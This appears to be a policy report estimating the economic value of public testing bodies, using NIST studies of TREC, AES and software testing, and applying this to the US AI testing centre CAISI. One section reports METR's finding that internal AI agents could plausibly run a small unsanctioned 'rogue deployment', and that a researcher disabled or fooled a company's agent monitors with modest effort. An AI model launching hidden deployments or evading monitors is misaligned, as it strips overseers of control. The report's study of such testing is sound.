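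People who have received help may also overestimate how much difference it made. McKenzie (2018), in *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, tested this using a business plan competition that was run as an experiment and gave winners an average of $50,000. He asked winners how their firms would have done without the prize and non-winners how theirs would have done with it, then compared the answers with the measured effect. Winners overestimated how much the prize had helped their firms survive and grow. Non-winners greatly overestimated how much it would have helped their firms grow, but were fairly accurate about whether they would still be in business. The answers also did not show which groups gained the most.

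This suggests that interviews can inflate the benefits of a public programme, but the comparison with NIST's studies is loose. An engineer who has bought measuring equipment before probably has a better idea of its cost than a business owner has of how many people a hypothetical prize would let them hire. The problem is likely to be greater when interviewers ask about sales or the speed of innovation, because the company can't look up a price for those.

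Companies may also have reason to misstate what losing a public laboratory would cost them. Firms that rely on the laboratory have reason to exaggerate the cost, especially if they think the study will affect its budget, while firms that expect it to raise its fees have reason to understate the cost.

The sponsor of a study can also influence the choice of counterfactual. NIST's former Advanced Technology Program (ATP), which funded risky industrial research, also paid for some projects in NIST's own laboratories. Link and Scott report that ATP's managers asked for the old technology as the comparison in four case studies of those projects. This would usually give a larger benefit than assuming that industry would have built a substitute, so the results are not directly comparable with those of studies that made the other assumption.

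*Toward a Standard Benefit-Cost Methodology for Publicly Funded Science and Technology Programs* (Powell, 2006) found that studies of about 30 ATP-funded projects made inconsistent assumptions about what would have happened without the funding. A study of tissue engineering counted only the benefits that came sooner or became more likely because of the funding. Studies of digital mammography and composite materials credited ATP with all the benefits to customers and end users, because the companies said they would not have done the projects without it. Powell explains that analysts rely on their judgement because the data needed for a comparison like a controlled experiment probably don't exist.

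Shared funding makes it harder to estimate what would have been spent without the public body. In one photonics project, ATP and the National Science Foundation provided similar amounts, and the company believed that neither would have funded the project without the other. The analysts credited ATP with half of the benefits, which avoids double counting if each agency commissions a study. But if the company was right, removing ATP's funding alone would have ended the project and eliminated all of the benefits.

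### Who already tests AI models

AI companies test their own models before releasing them, and some also hire outside testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims still "rely entirely" on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they choose. That is too strong, since CAISI and some non-profits also test models, but companies do choose who gets access. Companies seldom publish what they spend on testing, which makes the largest part of private spending the hardest to estimate.

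METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, is one of the closest private substitutes for a government testing body. In spring 2026 it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with confidential information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company.

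One of METR's researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. A private organisation can therefore get very deep access when a company agrees. METR also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. These projects cover part of what CAISI does, but METR concentrates on loss of control, whereas much of CAISI's testing concerns people who might use AI for cyberattacks or weapons.

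METR's budget was about $8.2 million in 2025, according to Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an entry in a database of non-profits, which is close to the $10 million Congress allowed CAISI for 2026. METR accepts no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free computing on their models. A full economic analysis would add the value of that computing to the cost of METR's work.

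Donors also support Epoch AI, a non-profit that develops benchmarks and studies trends in AI. Its *Funders* page lists a $22.7 million donation in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also gave $8.5 million in April 2025. The 2026 donation is more than twice CAISI's appropriation for that year, but it may cover several years and supports research on many subjects besides testing.

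Commercial companies produce tests too. In October 2026 Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that it was the first benchmark from the company's partnership with CAISI. DualChem is therefore weak evidence of what Scale would have done alone.

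Foreign governments could replace some of CAISI's work, as foreign laboratories could have replaced NIST's thermocouple calibrations. The UK AI Security Institute, with its larger budget, is the most obvious candidate. It also helps fund METR, which has a contract with the European Union's AI Office. Closing CAISI would leave the UK institute, its funding for METR and the EU contract in place. If there were no government testing at all, however, METR would lose part of its income and the supply of private tests would shrink.

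R includes only the extra spending that CAISI's absence would cause. If METR would run the same test whether or not CAISI existed, the cost of that test does not belong in R because CAISI saves no one from paying it. The test still gives users part of what they would otherwise get from CAISI, so it raises S in the formula and lowers the value that would be lost.

Suppose a year of CAISI's work costs the $27 million in the White House request, and that without it companies would have spent an extra $10 million on outside tests. To break even, the centre would have to provide at least another $17 million in value through work that others would do less well, later or not at all.

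### What others could replace

Evaluations of models with downloadable weights are among the easiest to replace. Anyone with enough computing power and expertise could have run many of the tests that CAISI ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Developers can also give private organisations access to unreleased models, as OpenAI did with METR.

Private organisations can also write benchmarks, but some tests work only if developers can't see the questions. In July 2026 NIST announced a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A private tester could keep its data secret too, but outsiders would have to trust that it had not shared the data with a client or chosen questions that favoured one.

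An industry group might eventually agree on common test methods, but a five-year delay, like the one expected for thermocouples, would matter much more in AI. A temperature sensor can stay in use for years, while a delayed method for testing AI agents would probably come too late for several generations of models, including the ones companies most needed to compare.

Private organisations would find it much harder to replace tests that use secret information about weapons or foreign hacking. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified settings, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). ExecutiveGov reported that evaluators from several agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security. Private contractors with security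 clearances could run some of these tests, but the government would still have to give them the information and pay for the work.

For classified testing, the realistic alternative to CAISI is another government agency. The National Security Agency already decides which models count as having dangerous cyber capabilities under the June 2026 executive order. If the NSA could take over CAISI's classified cyber work, the benefit of having CAISI do it would be any money saved plus any difference in quality or speed. Assuming that the country would have no classified tests without CAISI would exaggerate that benefit.

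A public body may also be more independent of developers. A commercial tester that depends on an AI company for future contracts has reason to avoid embarrassing it. METR avoids this problem by relying on donations and refusing them from employees of the leading AI companies, but it still needs those companies' permission to test their internal models. Public funding removes the need to please a paying client, but it doesn't guarantee access, since CAISI also depends on voluntary cooperation.

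Private organisations are trying to develop stronger independent checks. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched a non-profit institute called AVERI in January 2026 to promote outside audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits of a company's information security, internal use of AI and safety decision-making, for which auditors would need secure access to confidential information. These audits would cover much more than tests of a single model. However, the proposal is not evidence that enough auditors exist to do them or that companies would let them in.

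The Federation of American Scientists suggests a federal clearinghouse to reduce companies' influence over private testers. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that chose to join, and assign each company an auditor. If Congress created it, private tests could become a better substitute for CAISI's. The cost comparison would then need to include the clearinghouse's own costs, including the fees and government staff.

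For trust to be CAISI's main advantage over private testers, the centre must also be independent of politicians. The informal reporting to the White House that PBS News described puts that independence in doubt. *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (NetNewsLedger, November 2026) also noted that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports. Officials can still act on unpublished results, but companies and researchers can't use them, whereas METR publishes much of its work. The public would therefore lose less without CAISI than it would if the centre published regularly.

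### Crowding out and attracting private spending

A public body can displace private work, an effect economists call crowding out. A developer that gets free tests from the government might buy fewer from commercial firms, and donors might decide that a non-profit no longer needs their money. The public tests would then partly replace tests that would have happened anyway.

Competition for staff could also reduce the net gain from public spending. Barnes, who founded METR, writes that it must compete directly with AI companies for researchers. A larger CAISI would look for some of the same people. Suppose 10 of its 34 planned new employees would otherwise have done similar testing at non-profits, which could not replace them. The government would pay for 34 people, but the country would gain the work of only 24 more.

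Donations to Epoch AI grew while governments were spending more on testing, but this doesn't show that crowding out is small. Interest in AI was rising quickly, and donors might have given even more if governments had done less. A better test would compare how private spending changed in areas that governments began to evaluate and in similar areas that they didn't.

Public work can also lead companies to spend more. In the 1990s, environmental rules required many firms to check their pollution monitors with gases whose measured contents could be traced to NIST. NIST's laboratory could not make enough of these gases, so it began certifying mixtures that private companies produced to its specifications, which let those companies expand the supply. In Link and Scott's account, the firms and agencies that used the gases received more than 90% of the measured benefits. The regulations created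 much of the demand, so a similar certificate for AI tests might attract less private spending if nobody required one.

Customers could create some of this demand without a law. The Decoder reports that large customers and insurers might press AI companies to accept outside audits. Public test methods could make such audits cheaper and easier to compare. If that happened, CAISI would be supporting private testers, even while some of its own tests competed with theirs.

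Sharing tools can lower costs for everyone, including governments. METR has released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of tests, for free, and at least one government unit uses it. That unit's tests depend partly on private spending that doesn't appear in its budget. Giving the government full credit for the results would be the same mistake as ignoring public support for METR.

Private money that a public programme attracts is a cost in a benefit-cost calculation, though supporters sometimes present it as a benefit. The benefit is whatever that money produces. Suppose the $25 million test method in the earlier example has no substitute and leads companies to spend another $10 million on tools worth $45 million. Total benefits rise to $245 million and costs to $35 million. The ratio falls from 8 to 7, but the net present value rises from $175 million to $210 million, so the additional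 spending is worthwhile.

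## Measured returns for search testing, encryption and software testing

NIST has paid outside economists to study several of its activities in computing. They estimated that a shared test programme for search systems returned between $3.35 and $5.07 for every dollar it cost. For an encryption standard, they calculated benefit-to-cost ratios of 29 to 1 and 1,976 to 1 from the same survey. Another study estimated that poor software testing costs $59.5 billion a year, but that figure is not the return on a programme to improve testing. Link and Scott, who reviewed NIST's earlier studies, co-wrote the search and encryption studies respectively.

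### A shared test for search systems

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) resembles AI evaluation more closely than any other programme whose returns economists have measured. NIST started it in 1992 with support from DARPA. Each year it gave universities and companies the same search tasks, scored their systems in the same way and held a workshop on the results. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) write in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* that TREC was meant to help researchers who had no large sets of documents to test their systems on and no standard way to compare results.

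TREC's main product was the test collection, which consists of documents, queries and a record of which documents are relevant to each query. A team runs its system on the queries and checks the results against the record. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the system finds, and precision is the share of the documents it returns that are relevant. Researchers look at both because a system could get perfect recall by returning every document, but its precision would be very low.

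People can't read hundreds of thousands of documents for every query to decide which are relevant, so TREC used a shortcut called pooling. Several systems search the collection, and human assessors read only the documents that at least one system ranked near the top, for instance in its first 100. NIST often hired former intelligence analysts as assessors. Pooling works better when many teams take part, because one system may rank highly a relevant document that another misses. A team working alone would have a less complete record of the relevant documents, even if it could afford the assessors.

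Sharing a set of documents also saves money. Assembling one could take hundreds of hours and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and some publishers charged for the rights to their articles. If 20 teams each built their own for $300,000, they would spend $6 million and couldn't compare their scores, because each would have tested on different documents.

Better search methods had stayed out of commercial products because there were no large collections to test them on. In the late 1980s Gerard Salton, a pioneer of automatic indexing, urged the search service DIALOG to adopt his techniques. DIALOG hesitated because nobody had tested them on a large collection, so it couldn't tell whether they would improve results enough to justify the cost of installing them. The largest collection in common use then had about 12,000 documents, while the first TREC collection had about 750,000.

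Search systems improved quickly after TREC began. Chris Buckley and two colleagues tested each year's improvements on the original 1992 collection and found that most systems had become significantly better by 1997. Their own system improved by 20% to 25% a year on one of the main tasks. Some of this progress might have happened without TREC, so the gains don't show what the programme was worth.

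### How researchers put a price on TREC

Rowe and colleagues compared what happened from 1991 to 2009 with a scenario in which no programme like TREC existed. They accepted that another agency might eventually have created one. British researchers had proposed a large shared collection in 1975 but couldn't find the money. In the early 1990s, however, nobody was publicly discussing anything like TREC. The scenario excludes DARPA's support as well as NIST's, so the result covers the whole public effort.

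Search researchers struggled to answer the usual question of what extra costs they would have faced without TREC. Many said they would have pursued different research altogether. Rowe and colleagues therefore used contingent valuation, a method from environmental economics that asks people directly how much they value something with no market price.

The survey worked like an auction. It suggested a value for everything TREC had contributed to the respondent's organisation and asked whether the true value was at least that high. After a "yes" it suggested a higher figure, and after a "no" a lower one, until the answer changed. The suggested figure came from this formula:

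Suggested value = (M + N × V × P) × X

M is a yearly membership fee for an organisation that supplies research data, set at $20,000 for universities and $200,000 for companies. N is the number of search researchers the respondent could answer for. V is the yearly cost of employing one of them, about $146,000. X is the number of years the respondent's organisation had used TREC. P is a percentage that started at 50% and changed with each answer.

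Take a company with ten search researchers that had used TREC for ten years. Its first suggested value would be

($200,000 + 10 × $146,000 × 50%) × 10 = $9.3 million

The next figure would be $12.2 million if the respondent agreed and about $5.7 million if not. To give a value below $2 million, the respondent would have to reject five figures in a row and then type in a number.

This design could easily have raised the answers. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that the starting figure in such a survey can influence the final one. They chose the method because they didn't know how many people would respond, and the usual alternative, which shows each person a single price, needs a larger sample. The wording may also have encouraged higher answers. Respondents were given a list of ways research might have suffered without TREC, then asked to imagine justifying their use of it to a manager or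 accountant.

Follow-up interviews showed that company and academic researchers had valued TREC differently. Company researchers mostly added up the labour they would have needed to reach the same quality on the same schedule without TREC. Academics couldn't have spent more, so they estimated how much time they would have wasted on poor data and on methods that others had already found ineffective. The company figures are replacement costs, so their total is too high if several companies would have shared one collection.

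### From survey answers to $3.35 and $5.07

RTI International, the research institute that carried out the study, recruited respondents through TREC's mailing list and the newsletter of a professional society for search researchers. In the survey plan it submitted for government approval, NIST (2009) expected to reach about 2,000 people and get usable answers from 5% of them. The plan also included a chance for respondents to win a $400 music player. The survey drew 404 responses, and the analysis used the 93 from people who said they worked for American organisations. Of these, 61 worked at universities or academic laboratories and 28 at companies.

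The lower ratio counts only the benefits that these respondents reported. The higher one also includes organisations that didn't respond, which RTI assumed had gained as much from TREC per dollar of research spending as the respondents. The companies in the survey accounted for 58% of the relevant industry research spending, and the universities for 47% of academic spending.

| | Reported benefits only ($m) | Including non-respondents ($m) |
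|---|---|---|
| Benefits to companies | 90.2 | 125.9 |
| Benefits to universities and government laboratories | 14.8 | 27.1 |
| Total benefits | 105.1 | 153.0 |
| Total costs | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Present value of benefits in 1991 | 53.3 | 80.7 |
| Present value of costs in 1991 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Net present value | 37.4 | 64.7 |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 3.35 | 5.07 |

All amounts are in 2009 dollars, and the present values use a 7% discount rate. The social rates of return, 128% and 250%, are so high because TREC cost only $0.75 million in its first year and large benefits began two years later.

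Both ratios depend on the same survey answers, so they are not the ends of a margin of error. If respondents overstated TREC's value, both are too high. But the lower ratio avoids one likely source of exaggeration. People on TREC's mailing list probably used TREC more than other researchers did, so organisations that didn't respond may have gained less for each dollar spent on research.

A few companies also had a large influence on the result. Only 13 respondents from American search and software companies gave a value for TREC's past contribution, and their answers ranged from $0.1 million to $27.6 million. If the largest answer was added to the total unchanged, it made up about a quarter of all reported benefits. Without it, the lower ratio would be roughly 2.5.

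The costs include $11.2 million from NIST, $5.9 million from DARPA, $10.1 million from other government agencies and $1.9 million from outside organisations. Participants spent another $1.0 million on travel and fees. Rowe and colleagues left out the time participants spent on TREC tasks because participants would have spent it on research anyway.

The text gives TREC's total cost as $41.7 million before participants' expenses, but the separate amounts add up to $29.0 million, and the ratios use the smaller total. The larger number is probably a mistake. If it were correct, the ratios would fall to about 2.4 and 3.6. The accounts also show no spending by NIST or DARPA in 1997, although 51 organisations took part in TREC that year. Using the average of the years before and after for 1997 would lower the ratios only slightly, to about 3.1 and 4.7.

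RTI also asked what a service like TREC would be worth to each organisation over the following year if another body took it over and charged for it. The answers totalled $5.2 million, or $7 million with non-respondents included, which is roughly 3 to 4 times the yearly cost of about $1.7 million. People may find it easier to put a price on next year's service than on 17 years of past help, so the similar result gives the main estimate some support. But the same people answered both questions, and none had to pay the amount they gave.

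The ratios leave out the benefits to people who use search engines, the value of training students and the value of new companies. The economist Hal Varian told RTI that the founder of the search engine Inktomi built it on a formula from a paper presented at TREC. This one case could be worth more than all the benefits in the table, but nobody knows whether the founder would have found an equally good formula elsewhere.

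### The 3.15 billion hours

Rowe and colleagues made a separate, much rougher estimate for people who search the web. They asked search researchers how much faster a user could find something with a 2009 search engine than with a 1999 one, on the same computer and the same web. The average answer was 215%, which Rowe and colleagues treated as taking a little under half the time. Respondents credited TREC with 32% of the improvement.

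Americans spent about 8.6 billion hours using search engines from 1999 to 2009. The calculation then appears to be

8.64 billion × 2.15 = 18.6 billion hours without any improvement

18.6 billion − 8.6 billion = about 9.9 billion hours saved

9.9 billion × 32% = about 3.15 billion hours saved because of TREC

This estimate applies the full 2009 improvement to every year since 1999, although Rowe and colleagues say they assumed steady growth. If the improvement had grown evenly from zero in 1999, the saving would be about 2.2 billion hours.

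Even that may be too high. People would probably have searched less with slower search engines, which is why Rowe and colleagues write "up to" 3.15 billion hours. The 32% is also a guess by people who had worked with TREC. Varian, who was Google's chief economist, praised the programme but thought it had influenced web search less from the early 2000s, when TREC's collections became much smaller than those of the search companies. Most of the hours in the calculation date from after that.

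The benefit-cost ratios don't include these hours. Valuing them at just $1 each would add $3.15 billion, about 20 times all the benefits that Rowe and colleagues counted, and the ratios would then depend almost entirely on two guesses about search engines.

### The Advanced Encryption Standard

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a cipher, a method of scrambling data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It replaced the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. DES had about 72 quadrillion possible keys, but by the 1990s computers were becoming fast enough to try them all. Many organisations used Triple DES, a stronger but slower version, while they waited for a replacement.

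In 1997 NIST announced an open competition to choose a new encryption standard. It received 15 ciphers, which cryptographers around the world tried to break. In 2000 it chose Rijndael, designed by two Belgian cryptographers, and in 2001 it published the cipher as a federal standard, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). NIST also oversees a programme in which independent laboratories check that products use AES correctly.

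Leech, Ferris and Scott (2018), in *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017*, asked what it would have cost industry to develop and adopt a strong successor to DES without NIST. In their counterfactual, companies use several competing ciphers until about 2005, after which one gradually becomes common. They modeled that cipher on Camellia, a Japanese cipher similar to AES that came out in 2000.

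The online survey ran for six weeks in early 2018. Professional associations, many of them for security specialists, passed it on to their members. It received 169 responses, but only 74 contained enough information to calculate any benefit. These came from 33 private users of encryption, 4 public agencies and 37 suppliers and specialists.

| Benefit | Who reported it | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
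| Faster processing | Users | 24 |
| Fewer problems linking systems that use different ciphers | Users | 16 |
| Less testing of whether products work together | Suppliers | 30 |
| Less work choosing and checking products before buying | Users | 21 |
| Less work on other technical standards | Users and suppliers | 36 |
| Sales not lost while other standards were delayed | Suppliers | 10 |
| Customers' confidence in independently checked products | Suppliers | 26 |
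| Errors found and corrected during those checks | Suppliers | 27 |
| Faster growth of international sales | Suppliers | 15 |

Leech and colleagues also counted data breaches that users avoided. Most users who answered the question expected breaches to increase with the number of different encryption networks a company had to deal with, and many expected an exponential increase. The researchers assumed only one extra network and a linear increase, and valued each avoided breach at the average cost found in yearly industry surveys.

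Some of these benefits are gains to society, such as needing less computing power for the same work. The sales figures are more doubtful. Leech and colleagues treated a supplier's lost revenue as lost profit because they assumed its costs would have stayed the same. But rivals would have made some of those sales, so society would have lost less.

### From 29 to 1 to 1,976 to 1

The ratio of 29 to 1 uses only the 74 respondents with usable answers. Their yearly benefits rose from $1.8 million in 1998 to $399 million in 2017, in 2017 dollars. At a 7% discount rate, the benefits were worth $875.1 million in 1996 and NIST's costs $30.6 million:

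$875.1 million / $30.6 million = 28.6

This calculation gives too low a ratio because it compares benefits to 74 respondents with the cost of serving the whole country, which leaves out most of the organisations that gained from AES. It also leaves out benefits that many respondents described but couldn't put a number on.

The costs are incomplete as well, because they include only NIST's spending. More than three quarters of private users said moving to AES required significant changes to their hardware or software. Any new cipher would have required some of that spending, so only the extra spending due to AES should be counted. If that extra spending had a present value of $100 million across the 74 respondents, the ratio would drop from 29 to 6.7.

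To reach the larger ratios, Leech and colleagues first estimated benefits for the other 95 respondents. They used the 74 usable answers to build a statistical model that predicted an organisation's benefit from its industry and its role, such as user or supplier. The model explained 38% of the variation between respondents. It gave the 95 organisations a combined benefit of about $5.3 billion, more than the $3.6 billion for the 74 that had supplied figures. These amounts are values in 2017, when NIST's costs had grown with interest to $126.8 million:

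$8,899 million / $126.8 million = 70.2

They then scaled up from the respondents to whole sectors of the economy, using employment:

Sector benefit = respondents' benefit / respondents' share of the sector's jobs

| Sector | Respondents | Their benefit ($bn) | Their share of jobs | Sector benefit ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 45 | 0.91 | 14.4% | 6.29 |
| Information | 47 | 1.09 | 58.0% | 1.88 |
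| Finance and insurance | 42 | 2.69 | 9.3% | 28.95 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 41 | 2.03 | 4.5% | 45.60 |
| Education | 12 | 0.09 | 0.4% | 23.43 |
| Health care and social assistance | 13 | 0.56 | 0.4% | 124.40 |
| Public administration | 16 | 0.38 | 1.9% | 20.05 |
| Total | | 7.74 | | 250.60 |

Some organisations worked in more than one sector, so they appear in several rows with their benefits divided between them. The final ratio is

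$250.6 billion / $126.8 million = 1,976

Half of the $250.6 billion comes from 13 respondents in health care. Their organisations employed about 90,000 of the sector's 20 million workers, so the calculation multiplied their benefits by 224. The calculation therefore assumes that every hospital, clinic and care home gained about $6,200 per worker, compared with about $500 in manufacturing. The respondents chose to answer a long survey about encryption, so they probably relied on encryption more than a typical health-care employer did. Leaving out health care would cut the ratio to about 995.

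Leech and colleagues call the $250 billion a lower bound because they excluded sectors with fewer than ten respondents and many benefits that people could not quantify. But in an appendix they write that the true value of the benefits they measured could be much lower or much higher. The appendix's description is better, because the missing benefits would raise the total but may not outweigh the possible error from multiplying a few answers by more than 200.

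The figures people quote from the study also refer to different years. The $844.5 million net present value for the 74 respondents is a value in 1996, while the $250 billion is a value in 2017 and includes two decades of interest at 7%. Discounted to 1996, it would be about $61 billion. The study also gives two rates of return for the same 74 respondents, 81% and 26%. The lower rate assumes that each year's benefits earn only 7% from when they arrive until 2017.

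Leech and colleagues report ratios from 3 to 1 up to 113 to 1 for other NIST studies of shared technical tools. The ratio of 29 to 1 is within that range, but the ratio of 1,976 to 1 is more than 17 times its upper end. Both ratios are for the same programme with the same costs, so the difference between them comes entirely from the extrapolation.

### Would other ciphers have done the job?

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who helped design Twofish, one of the ciphers in NIST's competition, objected in 2019 that industry would have adopted other algorithms if AES had not existed. Leech and colleagues had considered this possibility in 2018. Some of the industry experts they interviewed thought that existing ciphers such as Blowfish, RC5 and IDEA would have come into wide use. Survey respondents suggested Twofish most often as an alternative.

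According to the study, several good ciphers would have cost more to use than one common standard, because suppliers would have had to support and test more ciphers and users would have had more trouble connecting their systems. In the survey, 71% of responses predicted some kind of split between industries or groups of companies, while 19% predicted that all industries would have agreed on one strong alternative.

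This answers part of Schneier's objection. If companies had adopted several different ciphers in the absence of AES, they would have had to pay to deal with the differences, so AES still saved them that cost. The argument is weaker for processing speed, because Leech and colleagues based that benefit on a test in which AES ran about six times as fast as Triple DES. A company that had switched to another fast modern cipher would have lost much less speed than one that stayed with Triple DES, or none.

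The bigger difficulty is how long the split would have lasted. The study counts benefits until 2017, although the most fragmented period in its counterfactual ends around 2005. About 88% of the present value behind the 29 to 1 ratio comes from after 2005. The ratio would be 5.4 if industry had settled on an equally good cipher by the end of 2005 and both benefits and costs were counted only to that point, or about 10 if this had taken until the end of 2009.

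Leech and colleagues argue that some problems would have continued beyond 2005 because countries and industries might have kept their own ciphers. That is plausible, and NIST's open competition probably helped a European design win acceptance in the United States and abroad. But the survey asked people in 2018 to imagine two decades without a standard they had long taken for granted, so their answers can't show when the market would have settled on another standard.

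### The cost of poor software testing

*The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002), a study by RTI for NIST, estimated how much the American economy lost because developers lacked good tools and methods for finding errors. An error is usually cheap to fix soon after a programmer makes it. If it reaches customers, the developer has to find it, repair it and distribute the correction, and customers may already have lost work. According to NIST, more than half of all errors went unnoticed until late in development or after sale.

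RTI's economists studied the car and aerospace industries and financial services. *Poor software costs US economy a fortune* (Accountancy Age, 2002) reported that about 60% of those surveyed in the car and aerospace industries had experienced significant software errors in the previous year. Inadequate testing cost those industries $1.8 billion a year and financial services $3.3 billion. RTI extended these results to the whole country and estimated the national cost at $59.5 billion.

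The two sectors account for $5.1 billion of that total, or about 9%. The accuracy of the rest depends on how closely other industries resemble them. But Weiss pointed out in Science News that the estimate leaves out home and government computer users, so the true cost could be higher.

RTI estimated that better testing could realistically save $22.2 billion of the $59.5 billion a year, assuming that improved tools would catch more errors early but not all of them.

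Neither number measures the benefit of a particular programme. NIST lists the work among its strategic planning studies, in a column for the yearly costs of inadequate infrastructure. The study was meant to help NIST and industry decide what research was needed. To calculate a return, an analyst would have to specify a programme, estimate how much it would reduce these costs and subtract the improvement companies would have made anyway. Companies were already increasing their efforts, and RTI predicted that the world market for testing tools would grow from $931 million in 1999 to more than $2.6 billion in 2004.

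Take an invented programme that costs the government $200 million now and reduces the $22.2 billion by 1%, or $222 million, at the end of each of the next five years. Companies spend $100 million a year to adopt the new methods. At a 7% discount rate, the calculation is

Benefits: $222 million a year for five years = $910 million

Costs: $200 million + $100 million a year for five years = $610 million

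Benefit-cost ratio: 910 / 610 = 1.5

If companies would have achieved half the improvement without the programme, at no extra cost, the benefits fall to $455 million and the ratio to 0.75. The programme would then be a net loss to society, even though poor testing still costs the country billions of dollars a year. Simply dividing the $59.5 billion by the government's $200 million would give a ratio of almost 300 to 1.

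## Choices that raise or lower a benefit-cost ratio

NIST reports an average benefit-cost ratio of 47 for 16 studies of its laboratories' work, but the ratio was 8 or less in half of those studies. A few very high results raise the average. The ratios also depend on choices by analysts and their sponsors, such as which projects to study, whose benefits to count and how many years of benefits to include. The number of years matters especially for AI tests, which can go out of date quickly.

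### Sixteen studies with an average of 47

The studies date from 2000 to 2010. NIST (2009) lists them on a web page that it has since updated.

| Year | Subject | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Role-based access control (second study) | 249 |
| 2000 | Reference materials for sulphur in fossil fuels | 113 |
| 2001 | Role-based access control (first study) | 109 |
| 2001 | Data encryption standards | 102 |
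| 2001 | Computer simulation of fires | 101 |
| 2002 | Traceable reference materials | 21 |
| 2008 | Measuring insulating materials for computer chips | 9 |
| 2009 | Methods for testing many material mixtures at once | 9 |
| 2002 | STEP, a standard for exchanging product data | 8 |
| 2000 | Laser and fibre-optic calibration | 7 |
| 2008 | Depositing copper wiring in computer chips | 6 |
| 2000 | Automation technologies for industrial construction | 5 |
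| 2001 | Voltage standard | 5 |
| 2010 | Search engines (TREC) | 5 |
| 2000 | Cholesterol measurement | 4 |
| 2001 | Automation technologies for commercial construction | 4 |

The 16 studies' ratios add up to 757, for an average of 47. The five studies with ratios above 100 account for 674 of that total, or 89%. The other eleven average 7.5. The median of all 16 is 8.5.

Two of the studies cover role-based access control, a way of managing computer permissions by job, so that, for example, every nurse in a hospital can open the same types of record. Together they supply 47% of the total. Leaving out the second would lower the average to 34, and leaving out the first would lower it to 43.

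Averaging the benefit-cost ratios of several projects gives a small project as much weight as a large one. Suppose one project costs $1 million and returns $249 million, while another costs $100 million and returns $400 million. Their ratios are 249 and 4, which average 126.5. But together they cost $101 million and return $649 million, a ratio of 6.4. To find the return on all the money spent, an analyst has to add up the benefits and the costs before dividing.

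Link and Scott give five more results from the same decade. The Baldrige programme had a ratio of 207, and four laboratory projects funded by the Advanced Technology Program (ATP) had ratios of 7, 33, 267 and, for injectable materials that repair bone, 5,400. Adding these five to NIST's list would raise the average from 47 to 318, but the median only from 8.5 to 9.

Some of the programmes covered by the 16 figures also have other benefit-cost ratios. The TREC study gives two ratios, and NIST lists only the higher one. Link and Scott give 145 for data encryption, compared with NIST's 102, and 11.3 for laser calibration, compared with NIST's 7.

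### Which projects analysts study, and for whom

NIST says it selected projects that seemed to have affected industry, rather than choosing at random. This raises the average benefit-cost ratio, because projects with no visible effect are seldom studied. In *Estimating the U.S. Government's Return-on-Investment on Scientific Research & Development*, a research agenda for the Federation of American Scientists, Mohsin (2026) describes the same problem across federal research. Agencies have little incentive to record failures, so analysts know more about the programmes that survived.

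A hypothetical laboratory runs ten projects that cost $10 million each. Two return $100 million each and the other eight return $5 million each. Counting only the two successes gives a benefit-cost ratio of 10, but the ratio for the whole laboratory is 2.4.

The two successes are still useful evidence. They returned $200 million, twice what the laboratory spent on all ten projects, so the laboratory as a whole paid off even if the other eight achieved nothing. NIST could likewise compare the combined benefits found in its selected studies with the full cost of its laboratories. This would avoid the assumption that unstudied projects did as well as the studied ones, which an average of 47 might lead readers to make.

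The timing of a study also affects its result. Link and Scott think the first study of role-based access control came too early, because few organisations had adopted the method. The second study's ratio was more than twice as high. The cholesterol study came too late, when people no longer remembered enough to estimate the early benefits. Both mistakes tend to lower the ratio, although an early study can also raise it if it counts predicted sales that never happen.

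NIST's Program Office sponsored 16 of the 17 studies in Link and Scott's review. An agency that pays for a study of itself has reason to choose a promising project, even if the economists then work independently. The one study the office did not sponsor was ATP's study of its four laboratory projects. Their benefit-cost ratios ranged from 7 to 5,400, even though all four were compared with the old technology.

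The choice of consultant may also affect the ratio. Tassey complained in 2003 that outside consultants tended to favour one technique, and that analysts with different methods and levels of expertise had reached very different results for similar research projects.

### Small samples and large industries

None of the 17 studies gives a formal confidence interval, a range showing how far a result might be off because the analysts surveyed only some beneficiaries. Link and Scott explain that many studies had too few respondents to calculate one. A small number of respondents isn't always a problem. The survey on radioactive drugs had only seven, but they were all the American manufacturers in NIST's programme, so any error came from their answers rather than from leaving companies out.

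Now suppose an analyst surveys ten firms from an industry of several hundred. Nine report a benefit of $1 million and one reports $21 million. The average is $3 million, but without the one large answer it would be $1 million. The standard error, a measure of how much the average would vary from one sample to another, is

Standard error = standard deviation / √(number of firms) = $6.3 million / √10 = $2.0 million

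The usual 95% confidence interval would run from about −$1.5 million to $7.5 million, which is too wide to show whether an average firm benefited.

A small sample can make the ratio too high or too low. If a few firms in an industry gain a great deal, most small samples will miss them and give too low a ratio, while a small sample that includes one will give a ratio that is far too high.

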